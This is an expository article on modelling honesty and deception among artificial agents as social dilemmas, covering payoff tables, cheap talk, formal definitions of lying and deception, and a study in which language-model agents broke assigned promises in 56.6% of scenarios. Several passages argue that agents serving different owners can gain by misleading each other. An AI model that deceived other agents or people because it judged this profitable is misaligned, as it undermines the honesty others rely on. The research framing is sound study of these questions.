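# Honesty as cooperation: social dilemmas among artificial agents

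## What a social dilemma is and why honesty can be one

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so. Overfishing and carbon emissions are the usual examples, but sharing information can create one too. Suppose two software agents trade in the same market for different owners. One has good data on supply, the other on demand, and each sends the other a report before trading. Either agent earns more if the report it receives is true. However, sending a true report lets the other agent trade on the same information and take part of the profit, while sending a false one keeps the information private and misleads a competitor. So each agent does best when only the other one is honest. If both lie, each trades on half the information at best, and both earn less than two honest agents would have.

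### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. In the market case, the players are the two agents, and each can report truthfully or misreport. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) gives sample payoffs for the best-known social dilemma, which the table below applies to the two agents. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

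| | Other agent reports truthfully | Other agent misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Misreport | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent is truthful, the row agent gets 3 by misreporting and 2 by being honest. If the column agent misreports, the row agent gets 1 by misreporting and 0 by being honest. Misreporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. The column agent has the same payoffs, so both misreport and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both were honest.

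That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard formula. Write $s_i^*$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}^*$ for the strategies of everyone else and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

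for every player $i$ and every strategy $s_i$ that the player could switch to. Note that this only rules out gains from changing alone. The two traders would both gain by switching to honesty together, and mutual misreporting is an equilibrium anyway.

A player cooperates by taking the action that serves the group while giving up or risking some of their own payoff, and defects by taking the selfish action. Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in symmetric games of this size. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (for "sucker"). A game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

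The argument from dominance holds for players who care only about the payoffs in the table, which may or may not describe a given software agent. It does not predict what people do. Jung and Hoey point out that human players cooperate at high rates even in a single round, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suggest that at moderate stakes people behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player does.

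### When the order of the payoffs changes

Other orderings also produce social dilemmas. Baumann sets four conditions for a two-player game. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), and it must beat being the lone cooperator (R > S). It must also beat an even chance of exploiting or being the victim (R > (T + S)/2), since otherwise the players could do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other. Finally, there must be some reason to defect. That reason can be greed, if defecting on a cooperator pays more than cooperating (T > R), or fear, if defecting protects a player against another defector (P > S). Baumann's own sample payoffs separate the two motives:

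| Game | T | R | P | S | Ordering | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | R > T > P > S | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P | 1 | −1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who is going to hunt stag, so the only reason to defect is doubt about the partner. Hunting stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, and how much trust the better one requires depends on the payoffs. With Baumann's payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag if the probability that the partner will too is above 1/2. Farrell and Rabin give each hunter 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets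 8. These payoffs raise the threshold to 7/8. The two traders are in a stag hunt if neither gains by deceiving an honest partner but a dishonest partner can harm an honest agent.

In chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or drive straight on (defect). Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate. Unless the players randomise, one driver swerves in equilibrium and the other drives straight on. If the traders were playing chicken, each would do best as the only liar, but two false reports would do so much damage that a trader who expected the other to lie would do better to report honestly.

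The story attached to a game is a poor guide to whether the game is a social dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of chicken in which two drivers get 1 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. An even chance of being either driver in that case is worth 1, the same as mutual cooperation. Baumann's third condition requires mutual cooperation to be worth more, so this game fails it.

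### More than two players

The standard dilemma for larger groups is the public goods game. Each player may pay into a common pool, a multiplier enlarges the pool, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they paid. With $M$ players, of whom $M_C$ contribute an amount $c$ each, and a multiplier $r$, the net payoffs are

$$\text{contribute: } \frac{r\,c\,M_C}{M} - c \qquad\qquad \text{withhold: } \frac{r\,c\,M_C}{M}$$

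*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) uses groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. If all five contribute, each receives 3 and nets 2. If one withholds, each member's share falls to 2.4, so the withholder nets 2.4 and the four contributors net 1.4. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. A lone contributor would get back 0.6, a net loss of 0.4.

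A contributor recovers r/M of each unit it pays, which here is 0.6. Because this is below 1, a player always gains 0.4 by withholding a unit, while each of the other four players loses 0.6. The dilemma exists whenever r is between 1 and M. If r is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff, and if r is above M, every contributor profits from its own contribution.

Sarkadi and colleagues treat shared knowledge as the public good, to which cooperators contribute truthful information and deceivers contribute false information. Their payoff formula gives a false contribution the same value as no contribution. This probably understates the harm of deception, since a false finding can do more damage than no finding.

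### When a listener has reason to believe

None of this explains why anyone would act on a report. Much communication between agents is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Nonverifiable here means that the listener cannot check the message when it arrives. "Cheap" refers only to the direct cost of sending it. As Farrell and Rabin stress, talk still changes payoffs through what the listener does next, and a listener who acts on bad information may hurt the speaker too.

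How much such talk can achieve depends on how far the players' interests agree. They agree completely in games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and must choose among four restaurants, three of them good. Meeting at any of the good ones is worth 3 to each of them, and Susan gets nothing (or worse) if they miss each other. If Susan says where she is going, Roberto can believe her, because a lie would only leave her eating alone.

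The other extreme is pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) uses the example of the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The attacker announces a target, Calais or Normandy, and then both sides choose where to commit their forces. An undefended Calais is worth a to the attacker (with a > 1), an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and a defended target is worth 0. If the defender believed announcements, the attacker would announce one place and land at the other. A defender who understands this ignores the message, so announcements have no effect, whether true or false. The attacker goes to Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), and the defender guards Normandy with the same probability. Crawford wanted to explain why such lies sometimes work anyway, and the explanation required some players who reason only a step or two ahead, including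 defenders who believe what they are told.

Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, lie between these ends and include all the social dilemmas above. In these games, a speaker can have a reason to mislead while the listener still has a reason to pay attention. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this range with a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, she tells the employer the truth. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her claims carry no information. If she wants the employer to overrate her, but only slightly, precise claims are not credible but vague ones can be. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare, since the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two strategies contain some common interest.

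Announcements of plans raise a further difficulty because the speaker can still change the plan. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such messages. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. Susan's restaurant message passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, since the speaker wants the other player to cooperate whether or not the promise is true, and gains by defecting afterwards.

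The stag hunt is the disputed case. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the partner to believe it. In Farrell and Rabin's example, being believed raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing here. Farrell and Rabin accept that his argument has force but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters hunt stag together.

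### Honesty as the cooperative act

Honest reporting can be seen as cooperation, because it helps others at some loss or risk to the sender. Deception is then the selfish choice, because it benefits the deceiver, harms the others, and leaves everyone worse off once it becomes widespread. Defining lies and deception exactly takes more care. Unlike an open defector, who visibly refuses to help, a deceiver passes for a cooperator and collects what cooperators give one another.

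McNally and Jackson (2013) quantify that difference in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. Their model contains conditional cooperators, who try to help only those who help others, "honest defectors", who defect openly, and "tactical deceivers", who hide their defection. Conditional cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector in a share s of encounters. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, so a deceiver gets help in a share q + s − qs. With s = 0.2 and q = 0.8, deceivers get help in 84% of encounters and honest defectors in 20%. If help adds 1.5 to the recipient's payoff and takes 0.5 from the giver's, then in a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators an honest defector earns 0.3 per round, a cooperator earns 1, and a deceiver earns 1.26 minus whatever payoff it loses by hiding. Deception beats cooperation there if that loss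 is less than 0.26. If q falls to 0.5, a deceiver earns at most 0.9, which is less than a cooperator earns.

The traders' table also depends on lies going undetected, though this is easier to miss. An agent that misreports to an honest partner earns 3 only if the partner acts on the false report. But misreporting is dominant, and a partner that knew this would ignore every report it received. Farrell and Rabin call such an outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which messages have no connection with the facts, listeners disregard them, and neither side gains by changing alone. They show that cheap talk about private information always has such an equilibrium. So a lie can succeed only if the partner trusts the report for some reason other than the payoffs. People seem to extend this kind of trust. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question each other less, than the theory suggests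 they should, and Sarkadi and colleagues build on truth-default theory, according to which people expect honesty unless something makes them suspicious. Whether artificial agents have a similar default is an empirical question.

A game can also label honest agents "cooperators" without being a social dilemma. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, class truth-tellers and investigators (honest agents that give up some payoff to check what others say) as cooperators and deceivers as exploiters. Each player's payoff is its advantage over the other, so one's gain is always the other's loss. Two truth-tellers get 0 each, and so do two deceivers, which violates Baumann's first condition, R > P. Such a model can show which strategies spread, but not that a society of honest agents is better off. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit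 Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026), by contrast, keeps the prisoner's dilemma ordering and adds a probability of telling the truth, which can change by mutation.

For artificial agents, the framing matters most when they work for different people. Dafoe and colleagues note that a machine whose aims match its owner's is in a game of pure common interest with that owner. Two such machines with different owners are usually in a mixed-motive game with each other, so an agent that is perfectly honest with its owner may still have good reason to mislead the other agent. In a negotiation, each side knows its own limits and can gain by misstating them. Agents may also be tempted to misstate their plans. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes, and a second car will make room only if the first one keeps moving and does not stay in its lane. Once the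 second car has made room, the first already has what it wanted from promising to move on. Agents that pool their findings are in something close to the public goods game, but an invented result looks like a contribution until somebody does the work of checking it.

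## Writing the game down: what counts as a lie and who pays for it

To turn such a case into a game, a modeller must first decide which acts count as dishonest. They can count false statements or false beliefs in the listener, and the choice matters because many lies fool nobody and some true statements mislead.

### Lying and deceiving

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception in a setting with one sender and one receiver. The sender learns a fact, called the state θ, and sends a message m. The receiver sees only the message and then makes a decision. Some messages have a meaning that both sides accept, of the form "the state is in the set Θ₀" (for example, "supply is low or normal"). Such a message is a lie if θ is outside Θ₀ and true if θ is inside it. It is the whole truth if Θ₀ contains only θ. These definitions don't depend on the sender's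 motives or the receiver's reaction. Ordinary usage seems fairly close. Sobel cites a study by Coleman and Kay in which people read eight stories and judged whether the speaker had lied. The speaker's belief that the statement was false influenced their judgments more than its actual falsity or an intention to deceive.

Deception, by contrast, depends on what the receiver ends up believing. Write μ(θ | m) for the probability that the receiver gives to state θ after message m. For Sobel, m is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent another message n, with μ(θ | n) > 0, such that

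$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,\quad \rho(\theta) = 0$$

In words, the beliefs that m produces are a blend of the beliefs that n would have produced and some beliefs that rule out the truth. Suppose supply is equally likely to be low or high, and an agent reports "low" whenever supply is low and half the time when it is high. A receiver who knows this gives low supply a probability of 2/3 after hearing "low", and is certain of high supply after hearing "high". If supply is high, the receiver gives the truth a probability of only 1/3 after hearing "low", but would have given it a probability of 1 after hearing "high". The report "low" is therefore deceptive (with p = 1/3), even though the receiver knows how often the agent lies.

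On these definitions, lying and deception can each occur without the other. Inflated letters of recommendation contain lies, but they mislead nobody if readers discount them by the right amount. A receiver who ignores all messages cannot get a false belief from them. True messages can also deceive. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which General Kongming waits in ambush on the worse of two roads and lights campfires there. The fleeing General Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick, takes that road, and runs into the ambush. If every agent in a simulation lies and none listens, the number of lies is at its maximum but there are no deceptions, so anyone who measures dishonesty in a simulation should say which of the two they are counting.

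Philosophers usually add that a deceiver must act intentionally. This is awkward for software, since it is contentious whether a program has beliefs or intentions at all. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and co-authors that infers both from behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy, so that it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Agent S then deceives agent T about a proposition if three things hold:

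- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
- S does not believe it.

Their example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. S gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if T does not attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one. In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S therefore gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. T does not attack an S that defends, just as it would not if it had seen that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. So when S is weak, T falsely believes that S is strong. A weak S also intends T not to attack, because if T were never going to attack, S would retreat and get 3.

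S has deceived T here without stating anything, so S has not lied in Sobel's sense. T's probabilities are also correct, since it knows that one defender in ten is weak. Under the definition, T counts as believing that S is strong only because it acts as if S were strong. If T would act the same way whatever it learned about S, then by this definition S cannot deceive T about its own strength.

The earlier *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. S has an incentive to deceive T about a fact if S has an incentive to influence T's decision, this incentive would disappear if T could observe the fact directly, and T would then act differently. This covers false statements, omissions, and agents that block access to information they do not have themselves. It also covers agents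 that mislead only as a side effect of pursuing something else. Ward and colleagues argue that this breadth may suit safety-critical systems. The version with intentions seems to fit social dilemmas better, since defecting means choosing an action for one's own gain.

### Whether an expected lie still deceives

In the supply example, Sobel's definition counted a report as deceptive even though the receiver knew the sender's habits. The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* uses fictional fireflies to show why someone might disagree. A firefly approaching a patch of forest assigns a probability of 1/3 to finding a mate there, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. Only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then predators start to copy the flash. At first, a firefly that sees a predator's flash lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, which is clearly deception. But once the prey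 have adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, so a predator's flash raises the prey's probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. If a signal means whatever it leads a well-informed receiver to believe, then the flash now means "mate or predator", which is true even when a predator sends it.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept the conclusion that the predator's flash seems deceptive but is not. Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett avoid it by taking a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have a common interest. When the sender is a mate, it and the approaching firefly both gain if the flash means "mate", so that is what the flash means, and it is false when a predator sends it.

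A reader's comment on the post probably gives the most useful answer for modellers. Suppose that 98% of people tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the other 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?", and the stranger says yes. The probability that the stranger is good rises from 49% to about 96%, and the probability that the stranger is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%. If the stranger is in fact an evil liar, you now give the exact truth slightly more probability than before. But you were deciding whether to befriend this person, and the lie has made you much more confident that they are good. Knowing the rate of lying does not protect a receiver against a particular lie when most senders are honest.

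Sobel's definition agrees with this only if the modeller divides up the states sensibly. Suppose the states are just "good" and "evil". After an evil stranger says "yes", you give the truth a probability of 4%, whereas "no" would have raised it to 100%, so the answer is deceptive. If "evil liar" is a separate state, the same lie is not deceptive, because only truthful people say "no", and hearing it would not have made you more confident that the stranger was an evil liar. The same problem arises with the fireflies if every predator flashes. So it seems best to define states by what matters for the receiver's decision.

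### Reports in a two-by-two table

In the simplest form of the game, two agents each decide once whether to send the other a true report or a false one. Suppose that a true report adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and subtracts 1 from the sender's, and that a false report changes neither payoff.

| | Other agent reports truthfully | Other agent misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
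| Misreport | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

So T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, which is the prisoner's dilemma ordering. Baumann's conditions for a social dilemma also hold. Mutual honesty gives each agent 2, which is more than it gets from mutual misreporting (0), being the only honest agent (−1), or an even chance of exploiting the other agent or being exploited ((3 − 1)/2 = 1). Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 1, because misreporting saves the sender 1 whatever the other agent does. More generally, if a true report gives the receiver b and takes c from the sender, then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the game is a dilemma whenever b > c > 0.

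This form is attractive because everything already known about the prisoner's dilemma applies to it. However, two things are hard to see in the table. The first is that the falsehood itself adds nothing to the liar's payoff. A liar with an honest partner earns 3 because the partner's report was true and the liar avoided the deduction from its payoff for making a true report. It would have earned the same by staying silent. Nothing in the table depends on anyone's beliefs, so it describes withholding information as well as it describes lying.

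The other is that the recipient has no decision to make. In reality a receiver can ignore a report. To see what this changes, suppose that a false report also moves 1 from the recipient to the sender if the recipient acts on it. The payoffs from a single report are then as follows, with the sender's first:

| | Recipient acts on the report | Recipient ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| True report | −1, 3 | −1, 0 |
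| False report | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the report is true with probability q, the recipient's expected payoff from acting on it is 3q − (1 − q), so the recipient should act if q is above 1/4. But the sender earns more from a false report in both columns, so q is 0 and the outcome is again the babbling equilibrium, with 0 for both. A two-by-two game of reports represents honesty and trust as a single act, although they are separate decisions by different agents.

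### A promise before the action

Agents also talk about what they are going to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, add a promise stage to six standard games. Each agent publicly announces an action, everyone sees the announcements, and then each agent privately chooses what to do. Only the final actions affect payoffs. If a is the full set of announced actions, agent i's incentive to break its promise is

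$$\Gamma_i(a) = \max_{a_i'} u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)$$

This is the most agent i could earn if it alone were free to depart from its announcement, minus what it earns if everyone keeps their word. If both agents in the report game promise the truth, the incentive is 3 − 2 = 1. In the public goods game that Shi and colleagues use, each agent has 5 tokens, and the pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If three agents all promise to contribute everything and do so, each gets 7.5. An agent that instead keeps its tokens while the other two contribute gets 5 plus a third of the multiplied pool of 15, or 10 in total, so its incentive is 2.5.

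Some promises are not tempting to break. In the weakest-link game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If everyone promises 5 and the others keep their promises, an agent earns 5 by keeping its own and only 4 by dropping to an effort of 4, so its incentive to break the promise is 0.

This form captures the order of events, especially the chance to exploit others who have already said they will cooperate. It leaves out private facts. Everyone knows all the payoffs, so an agent can misrepresent only its own plan. The formula also assumes all the others keep their promises, which an agent that has played the game before may have good reason to doubt.

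An agent can break a promise without having lied, because it may announce a plan sincerely and change its mind when it sees the other announcements. Shi and colleagues nevertheless call every mismatch between announcement and action a lie. In their experiments, the researchers assigned the agents' announcements, and language models departed from them in 56.6% of scenarios on average. That figure is a rate of broken promises and does not measure how often a model would announce something it did not intend to do.

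### Who gains from a broken promise

Shi and colleagues sort broken promises into four classes by how they affect the agent's own payoff and a measure of the group's welfare. In each example below, one of three agents breaks its promise and the other two keep theirs.

| Class | Own payoff | Group welfare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Rises or stays the same | A volunteer gets 0, and all agents get −5 if nobody volunteers. All three announce that they will not. One volunteers anyway, which raises its payoff from −5 to 0 and averts the disaster. |
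| Selfish | Rises | Falls | All three promise 5 tokens to the public pool. One contributes nothing, earns 10 instead of 7.5, and cuts total contributions from 15 to 10. |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Rises | Three diners split the bill. One announces a dish that it values at 10 and that costs 8, then orders one that it values at 5 and that costs 2. It loses 3, and the bill falls by 6. |
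| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | Fish stocks collapse if the total catch exceeds 9. All three announce a catch of 3. One takes 4, and everyone gets nothing. |

A deviation labelled win-win need not help anyone except the agent that deviates. If two agents have announced that they will volunteer and one withdraws, it gains 1 and the others gain nothing, but the case counts as win-win because the group is no worse off. A deviation labelled sabotage need not be malicious or foolish. If the only agent that promised to volunteer withdraws, the classification treats its payoff as falling from 0 to −5 and the group as worse off too. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the agent may have been gambling that somebody else would volunteer.

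The classes also depend on how the modeller measures group welfare, which Shi and colleagues do differently in each game. They use the total contribution in the public goods game and only whether somebody volunteered in the volunteer's dilemma. They acknowledge that other measures could move some cases from one class to another. The classification still seems clearly better than a single rate of lying, since two agents who lie at the same rate could have opposite effects on the group.

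### One informed sender, one receiver

In a sender-receiver game, the listener also makes a decision. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) studies a version in which the sender sees the roll of a die and tells the receiver either the true number or a false one. The receiver then guesses the roll. A correct guess gives both players 0, while a wrong guess gives the sender s and the receiver r. A receiver who disbelieves the message picks one of the other five numbers at random.

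| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | 0, 0 | s, r |
| Sender lies | s, r | 4s/5, 4r/5 |

The factor of 4/5 appears because a receiver who disbelieves a lie still has a one in five chance of guessing the right number. The signs of s and r give four types of lie, which resemble the classes above except that the receiver takes the place of the group. "Black" lies help the sender and harm the receiver. "Altruistic white" lies harm the sender and help the receiver, "Pareto white" lies help both, and "spiteful" lies harm both.

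Black lies do not create a social dilemma when a game has only two outcomes and the players have opposed preferences over them, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. This rules out what looks like the natural case for a study of honesty as cooperation. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an experiment with the same kind of game, gives sender and receiver 20 each when the receiver ends up with the truth, and 21 and 15 when a selfish lie succeeds. In the notation of Capraro and colleagues, s = 1 and r = −5. In the only equilibrium, the sender tells the truth one time in six and the receiver believes the message one time in six. The receiver's guess is then wrong five times in six, as often as it would be with no message. The sender's average payoff is 5/6, which is more than the 0 it would get from honesty and belief, so it has no reason to regret the loss of trust.

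For both sides to lose from dishonesty in a sender-receiver game, their interests have to overlap more. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which the state is a number from 1 to 5. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action that is higher by b. If b is 0, the most informative equilibrium has the sender telling the truth and the receiver believing it. If b is 2, the only equilibria are babbling ones. Sobel notes that in a standard family of such games, with a technical condition on preferences, the sender's expected payoff is higher if the receiver learns the whole truth than in any equilibrium. The receiver prefers that too. Honesty is therefore the cooperative act in these games, but a sender who would agree to full honesty before learning the state would often want to exaggerate after learning it.

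This form loses reciprocity. Only one player has anything to report, so there is no mutual honesty and the payoffs T, R, P and S do not apply directly. Capraro and colleagues partly restore reciprocity by tossing a coin for the roles in each encounter. A player then needs a rule for each role, which makes four strategies, including lying but believing others and telling the truth but believing nobody.

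### Shared knowledge as a public good

When many agents pool information, the harm from a false report is spread over the group. A public goods game represents this directly and lets a modeller distinguish an agent that openly withholds from one that pretends to contribute. Sarkadi and colleagues use such a game to model deception.

However, players in the basic public goods game don't have to decide whether to believe a contribution, because the multiplier applies to whatever is in the pool and the shares go out automatically. Giving tokens may also be a poor stand-in for giving information. In *Providing personal information to the benefit of others*, Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Schielke (2020) compared contributions of money with contributions of personal information and found that people may provide substantially less information than money, and that the shortfall is related to the emotional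 and cognitive burden of revealing it. An artificial agent presumably feels no embarrassment, but its owner might, or might have commercial reasons for secrecy. A model that sets the cost of a true report at one token could therefore understate how hard it is to get honest reports.

### Where honesty and cooperation come apart

In any of these forms, a modeller can label the honest act "cooperate" and the dishonest one "defect", but the labels are wrong in at least five kinds of cases.

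The simplest case is the open defector, who announces that it will contribute nothing to the public pool and then contributes nothing. A group of three such agents would score perfectly on a measure of kept promises, yet each gets 5 when 7.5 was available. McNally and Jackson, whose model separates open from hidden defectors, suggest that individuals might respond differently to honest cheating than to attempted deception. A game in which the only choices are honest cooperation and dishonest defection cannot represent that difference.

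Some lies help both sides. In the Pareto condition of *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, sender and receiver each get 30 if the receiver follows a lie and 20 if the receiver follows the truth. Honesty therefore leaves each with 10 less if the receiver is trusting, but does no damage if the receiver is suspicious. Capraro and colleagues find two equilibria without randomising in such games. In one, the sender lies and the receiver believes the lie. In the other, the sender tells the truth and the receiver disbelieves it.

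A lie can also conceal a cooperative act. An agent that says it will not volunteer, and then does, has broken its word but saved the group. It may even have had a good reason to lie, because if the others believe it, one of them may volunteer instead. If that seems unlikely, the agent can still step in at the last moment. This is manipulative, but the final action is cooperative. An analysis that codes every broken promise as defection will misclassify such agents as defectors.

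Zero-sum games, such as the invasion of France, are pure conflict, so they have no cooperative outcome that honesty could support. When a sender's honesty helps the opponent, the opponent gains what the sender loses, and their combined payoff stays the same.

The last case is honesty inside a group that harms outsiders. Corruption depends on this honesty because, as *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* points out, the parties to a bribe have to return the favour and not report each other. The paper describes a bribery experiment by Abbink in which people who kept the same partner throughout engaged in more bribery than people who met a new partner every round. Keeping the same partner would normally be expected to help cooperation, and here it helped people cooperate in bribery.

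Partners can also cooperate by lying together. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* describes an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi in which two people rolled dice in private, one after the other, and earned money if they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The participants reported significantly more matches than that, and more than people who rolled and reported alone. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions on intergroup dishonesty* cites evidence that people lie more for their group than for themselves alone.

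The payoff table poses a difficulty for a modeller because it leaves out the outsiders. Suppose the two agents in the report game belong to competing sellers, and each truthfully tells the other what price it will charge. Mutual honesty still gives them 2 each. But if the exchange lets them keep prices high and costs their customers 5, the agents and their customers together are worse off by 1 than if both agents had lied.

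## Checking whether honesty is an equilibrium

To find out whether agents will tell the truth or believe one another, a modeller needs more than a payoff table. The modeller proposes a rule for what each player says and a rule for how each player responds, then checks whether these rules form a Nash equilibrium. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the conditions for one sender and one receiver. The sender's message must maximise its expected payoff, given how the receiver responds. The receiver's action must maximise its own expected payoff, given its beliefs, and those beliefs must match how the sender behaves.

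### A promise before a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two agents in the report game can exchange promises before they send their reports. Promises are free, and after hearing them each agent decides whether to report truthfully. Let p be the probability that an agent then gives to its partner being honest. The agent's expected gain from misreporting is

$$p\,(T-R) + (1-p)\,(P-S)$$

In a prisoner's dilemma, T − R and P − S are both positive, so the gain from misreporting is positive whatever p is. With the report game's payoffs, it is always 1. A rational agent therefore misreports after every exchange of promises. A partner that knows this expects a false report whatever was promised, so promises give it no information.

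The argument holds for any language and any number of rounds of talk, as long as talking doesn't change the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin say that a real prisoner might threaten to kill an accomplice who confesses, and might be believed. In that case, the game includes a later stage where the betrayed prisoner can retaliate, so it is no longer a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Talk before a stag hunt

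In the stag hunt, talk can lead players to the better of two equilibria. Suppose that in Farrell and Rabin's version one hunter, Artemis, tells the other, Calliope, "I will hunt stag", and each then expects the other to hunt stag. Calliope gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits, so she hunts stag. Artemis faces the same choice and keeps her word. However, it is also an equilibrium for both to ignore the message and hunt rabbits, so this check shows only that talk can lead them to hunt stag.

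Aumann objects that Artemis would say the same thing if she had already decided to hunt rabbits, so Calliope learns nothing from the message. If Calliope thought there was a 0.6 probability that Artemis would hunt stag before the message, she should think the same afterwards, and that is below the 7/8 she needs to risk hunting stag herself. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

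Farrell and Rabin expect talk to help anyway, and their analysis of plans suggests a reason. Unlike a fact, a plan can still change when the speaker announces it. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and expects Calliope to believe her, she expects to earn more from stag than from rabbits, so speaking gives her a reason to do what she said. Aumann's argument assumes that Artemis chooses rabbits before she speaks and does not reconsider when she expects her message to persuade Calliope.

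Experiments give Aumann some support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found that the effect of communication depends on the payoffs, and that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the other to choose a particular action. In the stag hunt, a rabbit hunter gains T − P if the other player hunts stag instead of rabbit. If T equalled P, Artemis would have no reason to lie about hunting rabbits. A study of agents that talk before a stag hunt should therefore vary T − P before drawing general conclusions about talk.

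### How much a biased sender can reveal

Sobel points out that when a message is about a fact, cheap talk can work only if senders who know different facts want different responses. It therefore can't work for the job applicant who wants the demanding job whatever her ability.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the case in between, where the sender wants the response to depend on the truth but always to be somewhat higher than the receiver would like. In the standard example, the state t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the sender sees it. The receiver hears the sender's message and chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − t)² and the sender loses (a − t − b)², where b is the sender's bias, so the receiver wants the action to be t and the sender wants it to be t + b. The state might be the right amount to spend on a public project,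 with a sender who favours spending a little more.

Precise reports are not credible here. If the receiver took them literally, the sender would add b to the truth, and if the receiver subtracted some amount to correct for this, the sender would add that amount too. Farrell and Rabin explain why vaguer reports can still be credible. If the receiver recognises only a few broad messages, the smallest available exaggeration may be larger than the sender wants.

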